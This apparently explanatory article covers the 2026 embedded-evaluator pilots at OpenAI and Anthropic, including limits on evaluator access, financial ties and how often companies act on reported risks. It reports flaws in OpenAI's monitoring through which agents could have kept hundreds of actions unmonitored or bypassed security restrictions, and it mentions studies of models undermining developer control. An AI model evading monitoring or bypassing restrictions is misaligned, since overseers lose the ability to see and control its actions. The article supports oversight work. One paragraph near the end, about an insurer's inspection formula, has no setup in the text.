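METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, each had one researcher try this at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that agents could have used one flaw to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and that another potentially allowed OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions. A test of the finished model would probably have missed both, because they were weaknesses in the company's systems.

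In September, Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. One is Apollo Research, whose *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six people will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their developers' control during training, testing or internal use, and whether anyone could tell from the models' reasoning. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

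Many researchers say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only with staff OpenAI approved, though they can ask to speak to others. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property.

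Companies have a reason to set some limits on evaluators' access, since an evaluator could take secrets to a rival. Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that fit in a sentence, such as a new training method. A developer can protect bulk secrets by keeping the evaluator's work on its own computers and restricting what leaves them, but only confidentiality agreements protect the short ones. That might justify keeping evaluators away from some code, but it is a weaker reason for the developer to choose which employees they may speak to.

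The narrow scope also limits how evaluators can respond to what they find. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and that all are short pilots. Transluce has six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027. If a problem arises in training between those two periods, or in a run other than the one METR is studying, no embedded evaluator has a clear right to investigate it.

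Evaluators' financial ties to the company they assess are another problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since a December 2025 agreement. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds.

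Koivula and Tlaie warn that many assessors are small enough to depend on a single client, and that studies of financial auditing have found bias towards management under such incentives. They see Germany's technical inspection associations as a model. The first grew out of a group of more than 20 entrepreneurs who organised regular boiler inspections after a fatal explosion in 1865.

Even well-funded evaluators may not have enough people to read what AI agents produce. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site in total and left much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Embedding more evaluators would help only if they also had time to check the agents' work.

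A finding reduces harm only if the developer acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 179 significant risks that outside evaluators had reported in AI models between March 2023 and August 2026. It found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of them (86%). Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it, so the share that remains unfixed could be much smaller.

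The inspection formula can include this by counting a failure as found only once it is fixed. If the insurer repairs half of the weaknesses that the heavy campaign finds, β falls from 90% to 45%, and the lowest weekly cost rises from 31.3 to 52.5. That increase is many times the difference in cost between the light and heavy campaigns, so a slow repair team can matter more than the choice of campaign.

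A claimed repair should trigger its own retest. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the patches when they published their summary in October.
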